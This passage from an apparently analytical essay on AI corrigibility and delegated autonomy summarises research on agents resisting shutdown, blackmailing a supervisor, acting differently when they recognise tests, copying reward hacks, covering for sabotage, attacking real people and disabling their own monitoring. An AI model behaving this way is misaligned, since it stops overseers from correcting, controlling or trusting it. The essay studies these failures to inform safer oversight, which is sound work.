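The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the result. The fourth assumption may be the hardest to believe, since a company whose product has just switched itself off will want to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer raises this problem and several others. The system might shut down in a harmful way or waste time looking for the button. People might also come to depend on the system for years before it found the button.

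*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds that if designers reward a system for taking steps towards shutdown, it might stay on to keep taking those steps.

The proposal has an obvious drawback for an invoice agent, which would prefer being shut down to paying anyone. Conitzer offers it as one safeguard among several. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on the problem of AI systems resisting shutdown but have not found a robust solution.

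### Experiments on stopping language models

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They asked each model to solve a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

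According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials, and the highest rate in any condition was 97%. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers intend the reverse, because the system prompt normally takes precedence.

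The models had a task to finish and no sign that the shutdown mattered for any other reason. Thorstad cites a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, who told three leading models exactly how to comply. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Much of the original resistance therefore probably came from unclear or conflicting instructions.

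Tests that set up a crisis are also hard to interpret. In a 2025 test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates such results as weak evidence of self-preservation, because the scenarios made harmful action the only way for the model to achieve its goal. Some models also recognise that they are being tested.

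### Stopping newer models during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven more recent models on ordinary software work. They inserted requests to stop into records of agents doing the work and gave the models a way to verify each request. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time on average, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any single model on one set of tasks was 11.7%.

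Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller number of tests in which the agent lacked the means of verification, and others in which the agent read a false order to stop in a file or query result. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Did not stop, could verify the request | Did not stop, could not verify it | Obeyed a false order (of 32) |
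|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When the models could not verify a request, those that stopped most readily for the real overseer also tended to stop for an impostor. Fable 5 ignored almost every false order but also 23% of genuine ones. When it could verify the genuine orders, it complied with all of them. At least for that model, much of the apparent resistance was uncertainty about who was asking.

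The opposite failure has also occurred outside a benchmark. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents for two weeks, including the one that shut down for a stranger using its owner's display name. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and some got them to follow instructions from people who did not own them. Soares and colleagues meant corrigibility toward a system's own programmers, so an invoice agent that stops for anyone is not corrigible in a useful sense.

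In the tests based on recordings of real software developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first, and some treated a warning about their computing budget as a reason to hurry. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent the request from being made, and the models they tested were pursuing goals that someone had given them.

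### Resistance to giving up access

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents accept less autonomy. The study put fifteen models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept retraining or hand its work to a replacement. It counted an agent as self-preserving if the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome that person needed, whatever the agent's reason.

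The agents did so in 26% of almost 7,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among types of decision, it was highest, at 69%, for giving up access or computing power, and near the middle for accepting shutdown. So a manager can't assume that an agent will accept reduced permissions more readily than being shut down.

That 69% comes from scenarios designed to put the agents under pressure, and some kinds of decision had only two scenarios each. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode in a separate set of scenarios, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Milder consequences seem to reduce resistance, which supports the delegation view's preference for restricting an agent where that is enough.

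Who has to act also matters. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the step in 82% of the cases of self-preservation. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered, it blocked the step in fewer than half. The manager would do better to change the limit in the bank's software than to ask the agent to follow a new one. She should also check that the change took effect, because in 35% of the cases of self-preservation the agent promised to take the step and never did.

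When Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in only 10% of runs. The figure rose to 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, which a person might also hesitate to delete. Claude Haiku 5.5's overall self-preservation rate was 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the human, which is often what an overseer would want.

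### Developers' written rules

Developers also try to instil corrigibility by writing down how their models should behave and training them accordingly. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's legitimate ability to oversee, correct and shut down AI systems. Claude may object, and may decline work it considers wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist a shutdown or retraining.

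The constitution says that Claude's commitment to accept being stopped should not depend on Claude being unsure of its own judgement. This avoids the weakness in the off-switch game, where a system loses its reason to defer as it becomes certain. Anthropic says it expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but it treats giving them power that people could not take back as a much larger step.

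OpenAI's equivalent document, the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, forbids a model to adopt self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as a goal of its own. It deals with autonomy task by task. Before an assistant works on its own for long, it should have an agreed scope that covers matters such as what it may spend, what side effects are acceptable and when it must ask. Every scope must include a condition that ends the work even if the task is unfinished. An invoice agent following this rule would stop at the end of its agreed period and wait for the manager to renew its permission.

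Written rules do not determine how a model will behave. Anthropic's constitution covers Claude models in general, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates of self-preservation and Claude Opus 5.5 one of the lowest. A company that replaces its agent's model with a cheaper one from the same developer should test again whether the agent stops when told to and accepts a lower limit.

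## How much autonomy a good record can justify

Suppose the invoice agent sends every payment to the finance manager for approval during its first three months. It handles 3,000 invoices, and no supplier receives a wrong payment. The manager would now like the agent to pay some invoices without her approval. On the delegation view, oversight consists mainly of decisions like this one, and to decide well she must work out what the 3,000 invoices are evidence of.

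### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude in which a person expects something to help her reach her goals, although she is uncertain about it and has something to lose. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust between people in organisations, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the other party and consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. A record of correct payments is mainly evidence of ability.

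Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is for a given task. If the manager trusts the agent too much, she stops checking work that still contains mistakes, and if she trusts it too little, she spends time approving payments it would have got right. Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is. The manager might reasonably trust the agent to read invoices but not to judge a change of bank details, or trust it in an ordinary month but not during the year-end rush.

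### What 3,000 clean invoices show

The delegation view depends on the premise that good performance under supervision is a reason to expect good performance with less supervision. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) builds a four-stage path on this premise. In the first stage, people make decisions and the AI advises them. In the second, people and the AI share decisions. In the third, the AI works alone in restricted settings and people review its work. In the fourth, it works alone under policies that people set. The paper argues that human involvement should fall only as measured performance improves, and it uses driverless cars, whose regulators also grant permission in steps, as a model.

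How much measured performance is enough is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose for now that the agent got all 3,000 invoices right by itself. Let *p* be the chance that it gets any one invoice wrong, and treat the invoices as independent. The chance of *n* clean invoices in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

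$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that handles 50 invoices per working day.

| Clean invoices | Upper bound on failure rate | Bad payments this allows in 100,000 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 6 working days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2.4 years |
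| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 240 years |

The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the manager cannot establish that from three months of invoices without an error. A single error in 3,000 invoices would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, and she would need some 4,700 invoices in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 0.1%.

Real invoices are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. If the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, she has seen only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of suppliers whose layouts the agent misreads is then almost 10%.

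The manager needs to show only that the agent is probably no worse than her clerks, not that it is perfect. If the clerks pay one invoice in 200 wrongly, about 600 independent invoices, all paid correctly, are enough to show this. For routine payments, a record can therefore support more autonomy within weeks.

### Rare and severe failures

An agent's average failure rate is weak evidence about a kind of failure that it has not yet had the chance to commit. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a skilled forgery and the agent would pay every forgery. There is a 74% chance that its first 3,000 invoices contain no forgery, in which case its record would be spotless.

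The manager can fill this gap by sending the agent forgeries of her own. If it refuses 300 in a row, the rule of three puts its failure rate on forgeries of that kind at no more than 1%. But a fraudster who can keep trying will look for a kind she did not test.

She can also let the agent's limit depend on how much a failure would cost. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of *A* euros per payment, and can usually recover a fraction *r* of any money the agent pays wrongly. If she assumes the worst failure rate that the record allows, and that every failure costs the full limit, the highest limit she can justify is:

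$$m=\frac{A\,n}{3\,(1-r)}$$

With 3,000 clean invoices, an acceptable loss of 50 cents and no prospect of recovery, this gives a limit of €500. If the company could recover half the money, perhaps because the bank holds new payments overnight, the same record would justify a limit of €1,000. A limit of €5,000 with no recovery would take 30,000 clean invoices. Making payments easier to reverse can therefore justify as much additional autonomy for the agent as months of good work.

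The formula assigns large and small invoices the same chance of going wrong, although fraudsters prefer large ones. It also cannot be used for harms without a natural price, such as the agent sending every supplier's bank details to a stranger.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, base an AI system's autonomy only on the severity of the risk. They would let AI make routine, low-risk decisions by itself. For moderate risks, such as content moderation, it may propose decisions under human supervision. In high-risk work, such as controlling surgical robots, it may only support a person who decides. A better record alone would not move a task to another tier. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, expect agents eventually to work independently in finance and healthcare once they have shown they are reliable.

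When people can tolerate only one failure in a million decisions, the arithmetic supports Liu and Xu, because hardly any organisation could collect the three million relevant trials needed. But a record can still matter in such work if it is currently done by a tired person who fails much more often than that.

### Corrected and uncorrected results

No supplier received a wrong payment during the agent's first three months, but the manager was checking every payment. Suppose she rejected 20 of the agent's proposals in that time. The agent's own error rate would then be about 0.67%, and at that rate nearly 700 in every 100,000 payments would be wrong if she stopped checking.

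*Minimal Oversight* calls this problem masking. In its worked example, an agent's uncorrected record is 67% correct, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The results after review are then:

$$0.667+0.333\times0.70\approx0.90$$

Anyone who sees only the corrected results would think the agent was right 90% of the time. Removing the reviewers would raise the error rate from 10% to 33%. If the company keeps only the final results, better reviewers make the record more misleading, because they correct more of the agent's errors.

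The remedy is to base autonomy on what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. In the paper's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. The argument for using uncorrected proposals does not depend on these simulations. The size of the effect could be quite different in a real company, though, because the simulations used fixed catch rates and agents that did not adapt to their reviewers.

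An agent's uncorrected results are easy to record when it submits a finished proposal, but harder to record when a manager works on an invoice with it, because her hints become part of its answer. A company also tends to estimate its reviewers' catch rate from the errors they caught, which leaves out the ones they missed. To find those, the manager could have a second person recheck a random sample of the payments she approved, and repeat this periodically because reviewers' attention tends to decline.

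Masking also affects decisions about how much review to keep. *Minimal Oversight* calculates that reviewers must check about 85% of outputs to reach a target of 80% correct, if the agent gets 55% right before correction and reviewers catch 65% of errors. If the company can check only half, it can't reach the target in this model, whichever half it chooses. In that case, the paper recommends using a better agent, improving the reviewing or breaking up the task.

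### Records that go out of date

The manager uses past invoices to predict future ones, so she has to assume that the future will resemble the past. *Minimal Oversight* weakens this assumption by treating old results as losing relevance at a steady rate. In its masking example, the agent is right 80% of the time, but its record settles at 67% because new results arrive only five times as fast as old ones fade, and the paper cautiously counts faded evidence as no sign of competence. If it assumed 50% accuracy in place of the faded evidence, the record would settle at 75%.

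The same approach gives a rough date for the next review. In a reconstructed software project, the paper estimates that the best achievable quality is 0.86 and subtracts 0.046 because the work is complicated. The target is 0.75, which leaves a margin of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per period, the margin lasts a little over five periods. The formula overestimated this time by about 20% in simulations, so four periods would be safer.

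The model behind an agent can also change suddenly, which is harder to handle than steady decline. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) compared two successive versions of an Anthropic model on a task that contained a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The newer version did better, but a company would have been wrong to assume that either version's rate applied to the other.

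For this reason, the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need to be renewed after such a change. The manager could run the new version, without access to the bank, alongside the old one for a few weeks and examine the invoices on which they disagree. Until then, the 3,000 invoices are mostly evidence about the old version.

### Models that recognise tests

Since waiting for rare failures takes too long, companies and governments test models on invented cases. This works only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models are also getting better at recognising tests.

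A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tells Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But the company's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that test awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The audit used tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model judged the findings. Cheema's main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

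Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that awareness of being tested usually makes models behave better in tests. When peralice told Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark, the rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour in earlier models increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

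If this pattern is general, tests make models look safer than they are. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able both to deceive people and to recognise tests could appear harmless throughout its evaluation and then act differently in use. In the worst case, an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of them, only 600 of 3,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate under the rule of three rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

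The tester may not know which 600 they are. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor could identify them 72% of the time and mentioned its awareness in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, where they might detect awareness that a model does not express.

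A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models, and recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model appeared to think nothing was real.

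All this gives records of ordinary work an advantage over tests. The manager's 3,000 invoices came from real suppliers, and the agent had little reason to think otherwise. But it could see that every payment needed her approval, and that will change when she lets it pay alone. She can raise its autonomy in small steps and audit a random sample of payments afterwards. The agent makes those payments without knowing which ones she will check, so they are direct evidence of how it behaves when nobody approves its work first. At 300 audited payments a month, she would have a new record of 3,000 in ten months.

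### Agents that work with other agents

A company that is happy with one agent may soon deploy several. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents and found that the presence of other agents can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model version can.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that targeted particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the problem. Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 4% cheated when they could open a shared record of only honest work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, 94% cheated.

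Two explanations fit this result, and Vaid found some evidence for both. First, agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission. When researchers kept the cheat in view but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Second, a teammate's cheat shows agents a method that works, which may be why so many copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

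Suppose an invoice agent splits an €8,000 bill into two payments to stay under its €5,000 limit, and the shared payment log marks both as successful. If Vaid's results carry over to accounting, other agents that read the log may start to do the same, including one with a clean three-month record. Warning them at that point might achieve little. When an honest teammate posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the checker had already accepted it.

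The habit did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. So the company could limit the damage by starting new sessions often and deleting bad examples from shared logs, although Vaid did not test deletion.

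Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems of one type, and in most experiments the researchers planted the first cheat. The percentages are unlikely to hold for invoices, but they are a good reason to test agents together before relying on records they earned working alone.

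### Trusting something that cannot be punished

Suppose the manager had hired a clerk and watched him process the same 3,000 invoices. When she stopped checking each payment, he would still know that he could lose his job or go to prison for stealing. This is one reason people's conduct under supervision helps predict their conduct without it. No such threat restrains an AI agent. The company can retrain or delete it after a bad payment, but these are repairs, and the agent had no career to protect when it made the payment. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

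DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be liable for what their agents do, just as courts hold companies responsible when an autopilot or a medical device fails. But he observes that liability affects an agent's actions only through the precautions the organisation takes. If it takes none, liability only determines who pays afterwards. Agents could also be given something to lose, such as their continued operation. He thinks this would probably backfire, because an agent that wanted to keep running might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes.

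The asymmetry also favours the agent in one respect. Clerks are subject to punishment partly because they may have personal reasons to steal, such as debts or a friend who could receive the money, and an invoice agent has no such reasons. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated without gaining anything for themselves, and DeBardeleben's own concern is with agents that take a shortcut because it completes the task.

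His solution is to restrain the agent with external controls. The company should give the agent only the permissions it needs, keep logs it cannot alter, make its actions reversible where possible and have it refuse to act when its authority is unclear. The more harm the agent could do, the stricter these controls should be. A daily cap enforced by the bank will hold even if the first 3,000 invoices were unrepresentative, the model has changed or the agent has copied another agent's bad behavior.

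The record still matters when there are outside limits, because the manager needs evidence to choose the cap. DeBardeleben concedes that no set of controls can make up for a badly underestimated risk. The controls must also be independent of the agent. He cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge reviewing the episode did not report it because it shared the objection. If the company has a second agent check the first one's payments, and both use the same model, they may well miss the same forged invoice.

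## Delegating work to AI agents inside organisations

A finance manager can judge one invoice agent by its record, but employees at a company that runs many agents cannot check everything the agents do. The organisational case for delegation is that the company should reserve its employees' judgement for the actions that most need it, and let agents do more of the rest alone as they prove reliable.

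### The cost of approving every step

The invoice agent handles 50 invoices a working day. If the manager spends three minutes approving each one, she needs two and a half hours a day. With four such agents she would need ten hours a day, and the company would have gained little by replacing its clerks.

Agents can also take on much longer tasks than paying a bill. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how programmers use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and similar tools, cites an estimate that Claude Code succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The estimate is from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The 12 hours is the person's time, and the agent may finish sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already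 knew the project might be faster.

Companies leave agents to work for hours at a time. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting a coding agent at 10 p.m. and finding that it had worked until 5 a.m. If the agent had needed approval for each step, it would have waited at the first one until morning.

Managers of people have long faced the same problem. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who advised managers to set goals and constraints, leave subordinates to do the work, and assess the results. They warn that the comparison with AI agents is imperfect, because subordinates learn what matters from training and colleagues, and their manager can ask whether they have understood. For example, a new clerk soon notices that the company pays its smallest suppliers early because they are short of cash. An agent may not know to pay them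 early unless someone tells it, so the company has to write down more of what it wants.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager can keep formal authority while a better-informed subordinate gains real authority.

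In their model, the manager learns which option is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. She decides for herself when she is informed. When only he is informed, she does best to accept his proposal, provided that their interests are similar enough. He therefore has real authority over this share of decisions:

$$(1-E)\,e$$

Suppose the invoice agent proposes something for every invoice, so *e* is effectively 1, and the manager has time to study 40 invoices a day. The agent has real authority over 20% of the invoices if it handles 50 a day and 90% if it handles 400, even though the manager still approves every payment.

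Accepting an AI agent's proposals unread is riskier than in the model, where an uninformed subordinate proposes nothing. An AI agent may confidently propose a payment it has misunderstood.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than a company's policy states if people approve its actions as a formality. A company would do better to delegate routine payments openly, because it could then set a limit for them and check a sample.

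A supporter of the stopping view can reply that formal authority is still worth keeping, because a manager who approves most payments unread can refuse one that alarms her. But she has to notice it first, and research on coding agents suggests that people who answer many requests often miss the alarming ones.

### What people do with permission prompts

By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users may think harder about one large decision than about many small ones. Plans may also give them more to disagree with, since most individual commands are harmless.

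An experiment gives better evidence of habit. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a prompt showed them an obviously dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

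Anthropic also tested the commands on "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, so requiring a person to approve every action as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a finance manager. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison leaves out the disruption caused by blocking harmless commands. Still, the difference is large, and a manager who approves 50 invoices a day will soon have answered far more requests than the testers did.

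Many users had already removed permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and some of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy. In one test, a simulated user's 95% approval rate led the agent to ask less often about low-risk plans, though it still needed approval for security-sensitive files. This is convenient when approvals reflect judgement, but a user who approves out of habit also gives the agent more autonomy, without paying attention to its plans. A company should therefore base increases in autonomy on the errors that careful checks find, not on how often people click "approve".

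### How experienced users oversee a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people oversee agents in ordinary work. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that other companies had built on Claude. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions, so they measured how long Claude worked before stopping, how often users let it run without manual approval, and how often they interrupted it. From the other companies' agents, they sampled 998,481 individual actions. Claude classified much of this material because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it.

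Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

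Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. The sample covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

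Supporters of the delegation view can cite this result because people gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience with it, yet kept overseeing it by watching for problems instead of approving actions. Supporters of the stopping view can argue that the power to halt the agent became more important as its autonomy grew, because users who approved less in advance interrupted more. The study cannot show whether adjusting autonomy or stopping the agent did more to prevent harm, because it counted interruptions without measuring whether they came in time.

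A separate set of coding sessions suggests that users often correct an agent after it has responded. *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. Programmers can usually correct code before anyone uses it, but a finance manager who objects after an agent has made a payment may have to recover the money.

The two studies also differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. A company should not assume that its agent will ask at the right moment.

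*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that, with 5 of them, users could not readily intervene or redirect the agent from the time it started a task until it finished.

Anthropic concludes from its field study that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, and the permission-prompt experiment supports this. Anthropic recommends that regulators instead ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene when it matters. Such oversight may be harder in finance, where, as Anthropic acknowledges, checking an agent's work can take much more effort than testing code.

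### Approval according to risk and reversibility

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of AI researchers, developers and officials that May. On human oversight, it recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an agent's action is. People can approve actions in advance, monitor the agent as it works, review actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help. As the agent demonstrates reliability, the company can relax its approval requirements and give the agent more autonomy.

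A €40 payment to a regular supplier may need no approval if the bank holds the money overnight. A change to that supplier's bank details should need approval even though it moves no money, because it could misdirect every later payment.

The contributors divide the work between developers, who build ways for the agent to pause and ask, and the companies that deploy it, which decide when it must. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain.

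Under a separate principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. An agent with a good record may therefore need fewer approvals, but people must still be able to stop it. Both principles draw on expert judgement and current practice at AI companies, which are weaker evidence than a trial of the whole arrangement.

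### Overseers who lose skill and vigilance

People who only supervise a system may lose their skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to take over when they are most needed.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They cite research in which experienced programmers came to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct once it passed its tests. They also fear a feedback loop in which agents trained on users' approvals learn to write confident, simple summaries that tired people accept.

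The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes older evidence from flight-simulator studies, in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had also missed, or followed its faulty prompts. In some scenarios they made errors about 55% of the time, although they had the information to catch them.

These findings are a serious problem for the delegation view, because a manager who no longer understands invoices cannot judge whether the agent deserves a higher limit. They also weaken the stopping view, since she may not recognise when to halt the agent. Approving every payment again would give her more practice, but the testers who had answered the most prompts were the least likely to refuse a dangerous one.

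Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to help overseers stay alert, rather than relying on effort alone. A company can plant errors to see whether overseers catch them, rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and separate oversight from the job of getting the work done. It can also have overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, and do some work without AI. However, tracking how well people review amounts to workplace surveillance, and the company may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews.

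Another possible reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they are expected to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Some of their evidence about AI comes from early studies and users' own reports, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A company can measure it cheaply by planting a few errors.

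### Pressure to widen autonomy

Raising an agent's limit saves time immediately, but the benefit of lowering it may go unnoticed if it is a fraud prevented. People therefore tend to raise autonomy more readily than they lower it. In Claude Code, the share of command-line users with rules that let it act without asking was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Once a company has moved its clerks to other work, lowering the agent's limit may also create a backlog that nobody has time to clear.

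Companies can nevertheless lower an agent's autonomy if they plan for it. OpenAI did so with a model designed to work alone for long periods. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that monitoring during limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. It also built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. It would have been harder to withdraw a model that thousands of customers already relied on.

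Commercial pressure can also influence how quickly organisations delegate work to AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription types. Customers could choose another setting, and auto mode remained optional at first for large organisations. Anthropic says companies using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

It also gives safety evidence for the change. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even if the change was an improvement, a company should lock its agent's settings so that a supplier's update cannot widen the agent's autonomy unless someone at the company approves it.

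Agents can also act beyond what their users intended. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what people want. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents carrying out routine tasks had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Clearer instructions may help, but a limit that the bank enforces will hold even if the agent misreads the instructions.

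### Who takes the blame

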